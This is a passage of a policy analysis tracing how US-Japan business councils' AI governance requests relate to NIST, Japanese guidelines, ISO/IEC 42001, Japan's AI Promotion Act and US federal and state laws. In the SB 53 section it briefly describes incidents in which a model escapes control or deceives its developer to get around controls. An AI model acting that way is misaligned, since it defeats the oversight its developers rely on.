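The Councils supported CBPR in both years, as part of a wider programme on data. In the Japanese text of their 2021 digital statement, they called for interoperability between countries in rules, technical architecture and "trust anchors", the authorities others rely on to confirm that a digital identity or signature is genuine. They thanked both governments for using the Digital Trade Agreement to promote the flow of data across borders, and warned that digital protectionism was spreading. They also wanted work at the OECD to settle principles for governments' access to personal data.

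The Councils made a separate request on AI that year, in different terms. In the official English version of the *Joint Statement 58th U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2021), they wanted AI standards that were global, led by industry and based on consensus, "not closed ones in specific regions". They favoured governance that was "flexible, risk-based, and driven by a transparent, voluntary, and multi-stakeholder process". They also asked governments to work with industry on classifying AI systems by risk, and to weigh the costs of new responsibilities against the benefits.

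A year later, the Councils' 2022 digital statement was more ambitious about trade. They wanted the Digital Trade Agreement to be a model for the region and urged the United States to rejoin the trans-Pacific trade pact it had left. They added the new Global CBPR Forum to the mechanisms they supported and asked that new privacy rules not discriminate in design or enforcement. They argued that trade rules alone would not be enough unless regulatory and practical barriers to moving data were also removed.

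In 2022 the Councils mostly repeated their earlier position on AI. They dropped the phrase about closed regional standards and added that governments should aim to encourage private investment and get the greatest social benefit from AI. They were therefore already asking for two parts of the 2026 request, risk-based rules and international standards. In neither year's AI chapter did they mention interoperability or ask for rules based on use. However, they described Japan's upcoming G7 presidency in 2023 as an important chance to put DFFT, already an agreed idea, into practice.

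## 2023 and 2024: matching voluntary AI frameworks

In October 2023, during Japan's G7 presidency, the Councils added interoperability to their requests on AI. In the same statement, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, they asked both governments to promote the G7's new Hiroshima AI Process and to develop the standards that international rules would need. They were concerned about invasion of privacy, misinformation, leaks of confidential information and lost jobs.

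In the Japanese text of their digital annex, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also published, the Councils described the NIST AI RMF and Japan's AI governance framework as a good basis for interoperability between the two countries. They reasoned that both frameworks were risk-based and left room to revise the rules as the technology changed. The United States, Japan and the EU were all moving towards AI legislation, and the Councils considered compatible rules essential for using AI worldwide. They also warned that rules on misinformation and ethics should not hinder innovation.

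Within a year, officials in both countries had compared the frameworks in two crosswalks. Whether the crosswalks met the request depends on what the frameworks contain and how closely they match.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and it divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions:

- **Govern:** build a culture of risk management, with clear policies and responsibilities.
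- **Map:** establish the context in which people will use the system, and identify the risks in that context.
- **Measure:** assess, analyse and track those risks, including by testing.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most and act on them.

Each function has numbered subcategories. Measure 2.11, for example, covers evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

Under Govern, the Osaka company with the recruitment tool could name the person who can stop a release. Under Map, it would record that employers will use the tool to rank applicants, and that a bad ranking could keep someone from getting a job. Under Measure, it would compare how often the tool shortlists men and women. Under Manage, it would decide whether to retrain the model, restrict the product or withdraw it. NIST leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow all four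 functions and release products of very different quality.

An American standards committee still used version 1.0 as the reference in August 2025, when it revised the NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. NIST has also added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content.

### Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

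Japan's communications and economy ministries, MIC and METI, merged three older sets of guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The current version, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), divides companies into three roles. Developers build and train AI models, providers put AI into products and services, and business users apply it in their own work.

A company can have more than one role. The Osaka company is a provider, and the employers who buy its software are business users. If the Osaka company fine-tunes the underlying model, it also becomes a developer, according to MIC and METI's summary of the 2026 changes. The job applicants have no duties under the guidelines, but developers, providers and business users are all supposed to consider the applicants.

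The main text covers why companies should act and what they should achieve, and long appendices cover how. Each company should carry out seven of the ten principles itself: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three (education, fair competition and innovation) depend on working with the rest of society. Companies put the principles into practice through a repeating cycle of analysing risks, setting goals, designing a management system, running it and evaluating the results.

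The guidelines come close to the kind of governance that the Councils requested in 2026. Under them, a company estimates risk from how it will use AI in a particular field, then takes measures in proportion to that risk. The Japanese law firm Kitahama Partners explains in its *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) that companies do this analysis for each use case, service or product. Japan therefore had guidance based on both risk and use for ordinary products well before the conference.

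The guidelines are not binding and carry no penalties, but the law firm Kitahama Partners regards them as increasingly the de facto standard in Japan. The firm also argues that if a company skips a proper risk analysis and an AI agent then causes an accident, the omission could help to establish breach of contract, negligence or a product defect. This is more a forecast than settled law, because there are very few precedents.

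The ministries revise the guidelines every year. Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, was still the latest in August, according to One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), and exists alongside the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The new version mainly adds guidance on AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, and "physical AI", such as warehouse robots and self-driving cars. If the Osaka company turned its ranking tool into an agent that rejects applicants by itself, version 1.2 would recommend that the company decide which steps need a human decision and limit the agent's permissions.

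The text has also become long, and some of the ministries' advisers worried about small companies and local governments just starting on AI governance. In response, METI drafted a beginner's guide and MIC planned a chatbot to help people find the relevant passages.

### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

Besides their national documents, the NIST framework and the Japanese guidelines, the two governments share texts produced by the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 began this process after its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, and on 30 October its leaders endorsed 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. In December, G7 ministers adopted a wider policy framework that extended the 11 principles to everyone who works with such systems, as far as each is relevant to them, and added a twelfth.

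Under the first two principles, developers should find and reduce risks before release, and vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They should also publicly report their systems' abilities and limits, share information about incidents, publish risk management policies, and keep systems secure. Other principles cover labeling AI-generated content where technically feasible, funding safety research, working on problems such as climate change and health, supporting international standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. The twelfth principle is that everyone should promote responsible use and improve digital literacy. The code of conduct covers the first 11 principles in more detail, with steps developers can take under each.

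The G7 countries share one text, so nobody needs a crosswalk to compare American and Japanese versions. In that respect, it is closer to harmonisation than to interoperability. The countries could agree on a single text partly because it is voluntary and broad. For example, none of its 12 principles mentions bias by name. Japan has built the principles into its own guidelines, under which all companies involved with AI systems "should act in accordance with" them, so a Japanese company that follows the national guidelines will also meet the international principles.

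### From a business request to an official crosswalk

On 6 February 2024, American and Japanese industry groups submitted their joint statement to a government dialogue on the digital economy. The statement named ISO/IEC standards and the NIST AI RMF as sources for risk-based governance. In the version Keidanren published, the groups also expected both governments to lead international rule-making, building on the Hiroshima AI Process and keeping it aligned with their domestic regulation.

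The governments welcomed the submission. In MIC's *Joint Statement from the 14th U.S.-Japan Dialogue on Digital Economy* (2024), they agreed to keep promoting interoperability among AI governance frameworks, with the Hiroshima process as a guide. They also agreed that their new AI safety institutes would cooperate for this purpose. The American institute was part of NIST. Japan's opened on 14 February, between the dialogue and the statement (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025).

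The first crosswalk, on terminology, appeared on 29 April, ten days after Japan published the guidelines, and the second, on concepts, on 17 September. The Japan AI Safety Institute said the aim was to confirm how the two frameworks relate.

This sequence fits what the Councils had asked for, but business pressure probably explains only part of it. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* shows that NIST had compared its framework with the OECD's AI recommendation and the proposed EU AI Act in January 2023, and with Singapore's testing framework that October. A South Korean body added a crosswalk in December 2024. NIST might well have made one with Japan even if the Councils hadn't asked.

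### What the crosswalks found

NIST's *Crosswalk 1* puts the two frameworks' definitions side by side. Some are nearly the same. Both frameworks define a robust system as one that maintains its performance under a variety of conditions. However, the Japanese guidelines did not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and did not clearly mention resilience. The NIST framework does not define the Japanese terms "human-centric," "education and literacy," "fair competition" or "innovation."

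NIST's *Crosswalk 2* goes through 39 topics, from accountability to validity, and lists the passages in each framework that deal with them. For 33 of the 39, its compilers noted no differences. They described a difference for the other six:

| Topic | What the NIST framework adds | What Japan's guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Testing by "red teams" that try to break the system | – |
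| Deployment | – | Incentives for reporting problems after release |
| Decommissioning | Mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting a system down safely | Information for stakeholders once a service ends |
| Diversity of staff | Expertise from several disciplines | – |
| Drift (performance that changes over time) | Regular monitoring to detect it and respond | – |
| Pre-trained models | Monitoring, and documented controls on third-party technology | Measures against poisoned models and other security flaws |

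The match on 33 of 39 topics, or 85%, is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. According to the compilers' footnote, "no differences noted" means that they identified no major conceptual difference, and some differences may remain. The frameworks are also general, which makes agreement easier, since most people who write about AI risk recommend documentation, human oversight and monitoring.

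All 39 topics in the table come from NIST's playbook, a companion to its framework, so the compilers looked for NIST's ideas in the Japanese text and not the reverse. Fair competition, one of Japan's ten principles, has no row of its own, so an American company that relied on the table to prepare for Japan could miss that principle.

The second crosswalk notes no differences on privacy, on explainability and interpretability, or on security and resilience, although the first found Japanese definitions missing in all three areas. Both can be right, since two documents can recommend similar steps without defining the same words. But if an American customer asked the Osaka company for evidence that its software was "resilient", the company would have no Japanese definition to cite.

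### Following a bias test through the table

Suppose the Osaka company has tested its software for bias under the Japanese guidelines, and an American employer asks whether that satisfies Measure 2.11. The row on fairness and bias in the second crosswalk lists eight NIST subcategories and 28 Japanese passages, and states that there are no differences to note. It does not show which passages correspond to Measure 2.11, so somebody at the company has to read all 28 and decide which ones the test covered.

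The texts themselves show how far the company's existing work would carry over.

| Question about the test | NIST framework | Japan's guidelines | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the company look for unfair results? | Yes, it evaluates fairness and bias | Yes, it works to eliminate unfair bias, and developers check their systems for it | Close |
| What should it record? | Test data, measures, tools and results | Documents, and logs as far as possible, for a set period | Close |
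| Which kinds of bias count? | Systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive | No categories of its own, but version 1.2 describes NIST's in a footnote | Partial |
| Which groups should it compare? | No list in the definition of fairness | Race, gender, national origin, age, political opinion and religion, among others | Partial |
| What is validation? | Objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use | No definition, though systems should be verifiable | Missing |
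| What result is a pass? | No figure | No figure | Nothing to match |

The frameworks match most closely on whether to test and what to write down, and less closely on what the test should contain. A company could probably send the same file to customers in both countries, with a covering note on the three kinds of bias. But if it had tested only by sex and age, an American employer might reasonably ask for a comparison by race, despite the "close" match in the first row.

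The crosswalk also does not bring out a difference of substance. In the Japanese guidelines, unfair bias is a disadvantage to particular people or groups "that cannot be rationally explained". In the invented example from earlier, the software shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women. The company might explain the gap by the applicants' years of experience and conclude that it had met the Japanese guidance. An American employer who wanted a ratio of at least 0.8 would still find 0.75 too low. NIST does not give a figure that would settle the matter, and the first crosswalk quotes its view that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and can change with the application.

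Japan's 2026 revision, version 1.2, relied even more on judgement. The ministries reclassified discriminatory output from a technical risk to an ethical and legal one, because technical features alone cannot determine whether a result is discriminatory. They also deleted advice that treated retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, as a remedy for bias, since the documents may be biased themselves. Both changes seem sensible, but they make it harder for one country to accept another's bias test as a purely technical result.

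### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies using a crosswalk judge their own compliance, but under ISO/IEC 42001 an outside auditor checks it too. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routine checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. It has the same structure as their older standards for quality and information security, so large companies already know how to prepare for an audit.

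The company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. An auditor from a certification body then checks whether it has an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, and a method for assessing risks and the effects of its systems on people. An annex to the standard lists controls on matters such as data quality and information for users, and the company must state which it applies and justify any it leaves out. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and samples cases to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The auditor also checks that the company carries out internal audits, has senior managers review the results, and corrects the faults. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

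An auditor can therefore issue a certificate without testing a model. Suppose the Osaka company's rule is to test every release by sex and send any gap above 15 points to a committee. The auditor asks for the test reports and the committee's minutes. The release with a 10-point gap complies, and so does one with a 20-point gap if the committee considered it and recorded its reasons for going ahead. A competitor with a stricter rule and a much fairer product would receive the same certificate.

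The certificate has some value because a company with no procedure would fail, and regular audits make it harder to abandon testing when a deadline approaches. Customers also know from it that somebody will be responsible when a model goes wrong. But models can change between audits, and their behaviour depends on the data and instructions that customers give them. A customer who wants to know how a model treats applicants has to see test results for that model, preferably on applicants like its own.

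Companies and governments nevertheless use the standard as a sign of good practice. When the Japanese ministries updated their guidelines in 2026, they added Amazon Web Services as an example of AI governance and included its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. NIST's site lists a crosswalk that Microsoft wrote from the NIST framework to the standard.

With that table and the Japanese one, a company could in principle go from Japan's guidelines to the NIST framework and on to ISO/IEC 42001, but this can produce false matches. Suppose a NIST item covers both testing for bias and consulting the people affected. If a Japanese passage covers only the testing and an ISO clause covers only the consultation, each will appear in its own table as a match for the NIST item. A company that joined the two tables would wrongly conclude that the Japanese passage and the ISO clause match each other.

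### Public reports on the Hiroshima code

The G7 chose public reporting over certification for the Hiroshima code of conduct and agreed on a reporting framework in December 2024. Participating organisations describe how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers online. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies, according to MIC and METI.

Twenty-five is a small number, but the code is for developers of advanced AI, and there are far fewer of them than companies that handle personal data. The share of these developers that have reported would be a better measure. Japanese companies account for more than a third of the reports, which fits Japan's role in starting the process but makes the total a weaker measure of how widely developers elsewhere have taken it up.

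Of all these tools, the reports come closest to letting a developer do the work once and use it everywhere, because officials and customers in any country can read its answers to one set of questions. However, developers write the reports about themselves. If two companies both report that they test for harmful bias, a reader learns that both do some testing, but not whose model is fairer. Results from a common test would make the reports more useful to regulators, but developers would first have to agree on a test, and some would have to publish poor scores.

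Publication puts some pressure on companies to be accurate. A customer can ask a company to put its published answers into a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers, a power that supports privacy certification in the United States. Depending on the facts, it might also use that power against a developer whose report was false, but not against one that honestly described a weak practice.

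### Less paperwork but no legal recognition

Of these tools, the official crosswalks come closest to what the Councils asked for in 2023. But NIST states that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other framework, or that either framework fully covers the other. The bodies behind the Japanese crosswalk are NIST, which writes standards and guidance, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which develops evaluation methods. Neither licenses products, so neither could agree that a test done in the other country was enough for a product to be sold.

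Under the Japanese guidelines, a company that works across borders should obey local laws. If its AI supply chain spans several countries, the company itself should ensure interoperability through standards and links between frameworks. The crosswalk helps with interoperability, but it does not have the legal effect that a privacy certificate has in Japan.

In 2024 the two governments also had little to recognise, because both frameworks were voluntary. If an American employer asked for evidence based on the NIST framework, the crosswalk would help the Osaka company reuse its Japanese file. How much that saved would depend on whether the employer accepted the file, which no government had told employers to do.

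A crosswalk could become more useful if either country gave its framework legal force. For example, a regulator that required a NIST-style risk assessment could use the crosswalk to decide which Japanese documents to accept. The regulator would have to examine the 33 topics without noted differences much more closely than the compilers did, because a difference that hardly matters in voluntary guidance can determine whether a company has broken the law.

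It would also need an up-to-date table. The two Japanese crosswalks on NIST's list date from 2024 and cover the first version of the guidelines, which the ministries have since revised twice. They predate the 2026 material on AI agents and the reclassification of discriminatory output. Updating them would not be especially difficult, since the American standards committee has already updated the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894. A yearly review could follow the Japanese ministries' timetable.

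The Councils do not seem to have made this a priority. They met again on 10 and 11 October 2024, less than a month after the second crosswalk came out. The first request in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement 61st U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2024) was for more government support for research on semiconductors, large language models and quantum computing. None of the six main headings covered AI governance, which had its own chapter in 2023. A heading in the digital annex combines trustworthy AI with digital skills for workers. Headings are limited evidence of companies' priorities, but they suggest that the Councils had moved on to research and growth while the crosswalks still had no legal effect.

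## 2025: new AI policies in Tokyo and Washington

Japan enacted its first AI law in 2025, but it left companies free to ignore the government's guidance. In the United States, President Trump dropped much of the previous administration's AI policy in January, and by December he was trying to stop states from making their own. California and New York passed binding rules for frontier models anyway. A company that wanted its compliance work to count in both countries therefore had to deal with the states as well as Tokyo and Washington.

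### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, and the rest followed on 1 September. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes the Act as a "fundamental law", a Japanese type of statute that sets basic policies and leaves detailed rules for later. The Act defines AI to include technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, whatever its purpose. It does not sort AI systems by risk, use or computing power.

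Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025; official English version from Japanese Law Translation) sets up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan and coordinates the ministries' policies. It can ask ministries and local governments for documents and explanations. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it can also ask anyone else to cooperate, including private companies.

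Article 7 places two duties on companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business. They should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The first duty encourages companies to use more AI, which is unusual in a law that also deals with AI's risks. The extent of the second duty depends on the measures the government adopts. The Act has no penalty for breaching either duty.

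Article 16 gives the government its power to investigate. Officials are to analyse cases in which the use of AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods infringed citizens' rights. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures".

Suppose rejected job applicants complained about the Osaka company's ranking software. Officials could study the case, ask the company for its bias test and advise it to change the product. The company could refuse without paying a fine under the Act, although it might still have broken another law, such as the privacy law.

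Bad publicity may worry companies more than official advice. The government's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, from Japanese Law Translation, lists "guidance, advice and announcement" among its measures, and the Japanese media had reported that officials might name companies publicly. The Act does not mention naming. The law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) that nobody has clearly defined "other necessary measures", and considers this a reason for companies to follow the official guidelines. The government would almost certainly need a new law to impose fines.

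### Guidelines and a national plan

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and the headquarters published them on 19 December 2025. According to Clifford Chance, organisations should, under the guidelines, assess risk based on the sector, the use case and the system's intended purpose, and respond in proportion to the possible harm. The guidelines also encourage companies to run AI management systems that follow international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

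Of what the Councils would request in 2026, the main thing that Japan's national guidance still lacked was interoperability.

Under the more specific recommendations, companies should be able to explain where their training data came from and should warn users against misuse that could lead to unfair discrimination, for example in hiring. But the guidelines do not define "appropriate" AI, and they carry no sanctions. Clifford Chance still sees a practical incentive to follow them. If an AI system causes an incident, having followed the guidelines would count in the directors' favour if someone questions whether they did their duty to the company.

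These guidelines are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business, which the 2024 crosswalks mapped to the NIST framework. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary and apply to foreign companies that provide AI in Japan. An American company preparing for the Japanese market therefore now had two national documents to read, and the official crosswalks covered only one.

On 26 December the government released a third text, a draft code on AI and intellectual property. According to White & Case, companies offering generative AI would publish how they follow three principles or explain why they do not. For instance, they would outline what data they trained on. The draft has no fines, but rights holders and customers could challenge the explanations that companies publish.

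On 23 December, the Cabinet adopted the national plan, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The plan acknowledges that Japan lagged behind in using and investing in AI, and sets out to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Governance is one of its four policies. The government would immediately expand the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute to about twice its size, take part in ISO and IEC's work on AI standards, and keep promoting the Hiroshima AI Process. The government intended to review the plan every year, and the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) dates the next version to 14 July 2026.

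The plan gives priority to "interoperability" among AI models with different developers, applications and designs, which is closer to how engineers use the word than to how the Councils use it.

White & Case put Japan's draft AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year at 502.7 billion yen, including 455.9 billion for developing AI and 1.1 billion, about 0.2%, for governance. Guidelines cost far less to produce than AI models, so the small share does not by itself show neglect. But the plan took Britain's AI Security Institute as its benchmark and gave that institute's initial budget as about 20 billion yen, 18 times Japan's governance allocation. Japan may pay for some of its own institute's work under other headings.

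### Washington changes course

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023. In an order of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance". The NIST AI RMF was voluntary and older than Biden's order, so the review did not directly threaten it.

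The January order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Its three pillars cover innovation, infrastructure and international leadership. Under the plan, the administration also wanted to keep federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome AI regulations", according to IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025).

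The White House turned to funding after a moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress. StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan* recounts the defeat. The large budget law passed that summer did not override state rules.

Trump went further on 11 December in an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and assigned tasks to several officials in the meantime.

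| Official or agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Secretary | Make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 90 days |
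| Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies those laws |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress that overrides conflicting state laws | None |

The draft law was to leave some state powers alone, including child safety rules and decisions about how state governments buy and use AI.

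The order did not repeal any state law. To override state laws, the administration would have to win in court, persuade Congress, or find an agency with enough authority under existing law. Meanwhile, companies had to keep obeying state laws that the federal government openly opposed.

### California's law on frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. He then convened experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

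SB 53 sets two thresholds, according to the text in the policy database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The first defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold. The second threshold classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

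The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

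| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, including intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Risks from using models internally | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
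| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Staff who report dangers | No retaliation | No retaliation, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fines, rather like companies in Japan, although the developers' employees can sue over retaliation. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

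A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. The state sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, so a cautious framework exposes a developer to more legal risk than a lax one. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a similar weakness. SB 53 at least makes the frameworks public, so outsiders can compare them.

The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury, or if another part of the definition applied. One such part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

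SB 53 is risk-based, but its duties depend on computing power and revenue rather than on how a model is used. The policy tracker MultiState (2025) notes that the law regulates developers, not the businesses that deploy their tools. The Osaka company would have no duties under it for building recruitment software on someone else's model, and would probably still have none if it fine-tuned that model with a modest amount of computing.

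The law also includes a form of interoperability. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and following them counts as complying with California's. The developer does not have to send California a separate report, but if it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks state law.

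Only federal documents qualify, so a report to a Japanese ministry would not count. But if the two national governments agreed on a common incident report and Washington issued it as guidance, California could accept that guidance under the existing law. California would be free to refuse, and the arrangement would cover only incident reports.

### New York, Colorado and the other states

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order. She had proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording, but legislators restored some stricter measures in negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The agreed changes still had to pass the legislature when she signed, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains.

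New York gives developers less time than California to report safety incidents. CIO Dive reported that New York's law would take effect on 1 January 2027 and require developers to notify the state within 72 hours of learning of an incident, while California allows 15 days. A developer that met New York's deadline could probably send the same report to both states, since New York based its law on California's.

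States regulated more than frontier models. California alone passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) found other states working on rules for companion chatbots, AI in mental health treatment and automated decisions.

Rules of this kind matter more to the Osaka company than SB 53 does. In his December order, Trump singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might force AI models to produce false results to keep protected groups from faring differently. That argument is hard to apply to a ranking tool. If the company adjusted its software to shortlist more women, it would be changing a prediction about who will do a job well, which nobody can show was true, rather than a correct answer to a factual question.

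### Federal override or state rules

Neither national government had a binding general law on how companies manage AI risk. Laws on privacy, product safety and discrimination still applied to AI in both countries, and they could differ considerably. But companies could usually choose how closely to follow Japan's AI governance guidance or the NIST framework, whereas California could sue companies that broke its AI laws. Many of the differences in binding AI governance rules were therefore among American states, and the crosswalks between Japan's guidelines and the NIST framework did not reduce them.

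Trump's main argument for federal override was that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their borders. Developers generally release the same model nationwide, so a condition one large state imposes can affect customers everywhere. A single federal law would also benefit Japan, whose officials could negotiate with one government about one text.

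California's legislators passed their law because they found that the major developers voluntarily published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The legislators also wanted to learn of incidents in time to act. In an announcement quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Hochul said that her law and California's created "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind.

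For frontier models, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws was weak at the end of 2025. Two states had passed comprehensive laws, one modelled on the other, and California had exempted smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Few start-ups train models with 10^26 operations. The complaint is stronger for rules on particular uses, because a small company selling chatbots or recruitment software could face a different law in each state.

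California's legislators accepted part of the federal reasoning. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it also sets a statewide rule. Trump, by contrast, wanted to act against state laws before a national standard existed. If he succeeded, companies would have less to comply with, but the public could lose the incident reports and published frameworks with nothing to replace them.

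### The Councils meet in Tokyo

The Councils held their 2025 conference on 2 and 3 October, three days after Newsom signed SB 53, but they were more worried about tariffs. They asked both governments to "secure transparency and predictability" in trade and investment. According to The Japan Times, Jun Sawada, the Japanese chair, told reporters that business leaders had "a sense of danger over the unpredictable situation". David Goeckeler, his American counterpart, said he planned to ask the US government to improve conditions for investment.

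The Councils stressed that the public and private sectors should work together on "transparent, accountable, and risk-aware" AI development. This is vaguer than the "risk-based" governance they requested in 2021, since a company that only trained its staff on risks could fairly call itself risk-aware. The phrase also describes how people should develop AI without specifying what governments should require of them.

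The Councils' *Joint Statement 62nd U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) lists trade and investment first, followed by critical technologies and new markets. In the digital annex, also published by the Chamber, "Advance the Implementation of Trusted AI" is the third of five headings, after data flows and emerging technologies. "Implementation" suggests a focus on getting companies to use AI, which was also the Japanese government's main concern that year.

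### The terms of the Technology Prosperity Deal

On 28 October 2025, less than four weeks after the conference, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo. The signatories were Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. Besides AI, the deal covers quantum computing, biotechnology, fusion, space and telecommunications.

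The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) lists eight areas of work on AI. The sixth is to promote mutual understanding of each side's guidelines and frameworks, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable to encourage interoperability". This is close to what the Councils had wanted since 2023.

The wording combines two ideas that the Councils had treated separately. The governments would harmonise "practices", such as how a company documents a test, while their guidelines and frameworks could remain different. The phrase "as applicable" lets either government decide that a practice need not match. The clause also covers only guidance from the two signatory governments, so it gives Japan no say over the laws of California or Colorado.

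The seventh area may prove more useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, would work towards best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, and help to develop industry standards. They would also study advanced models and AI for particular sectors. If they agreed on a way to measure bias in recruitment software, which the crosswalks could not provide, the Osaka company could report one result in both countries.

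But the institutes' new "shared mission" was to promote AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem, and much of the AI section is about trade. The governments planned to promote exports of Japanese and American AI, from infrastructure to applications, along with "related standards". They also wanted policies that would help others adopt an AI ecosystem led by the two countries. Matching guidelines would help, because a Japanese and an American supplier selling a joint system to a third country could offer one set of documents.

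In its announcement, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the White House presented the deals as a way to "align regulatory and standards approaches". That goes further than the memorandum with Japan, which mentions no regulation that either side would change. The White House also said it would work with South Korea to reduce operational burdens on technology companies, but the announcement lists nothing comparable for Japan.

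The memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations and commits neither government to spend money. It does not set a date for comparing the two countries' guidelines or assign the comparison to an agency. Either government can withdraw by written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the memorandum ends after 180 days.

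## January to early October 2026: what governments agreed before the conference

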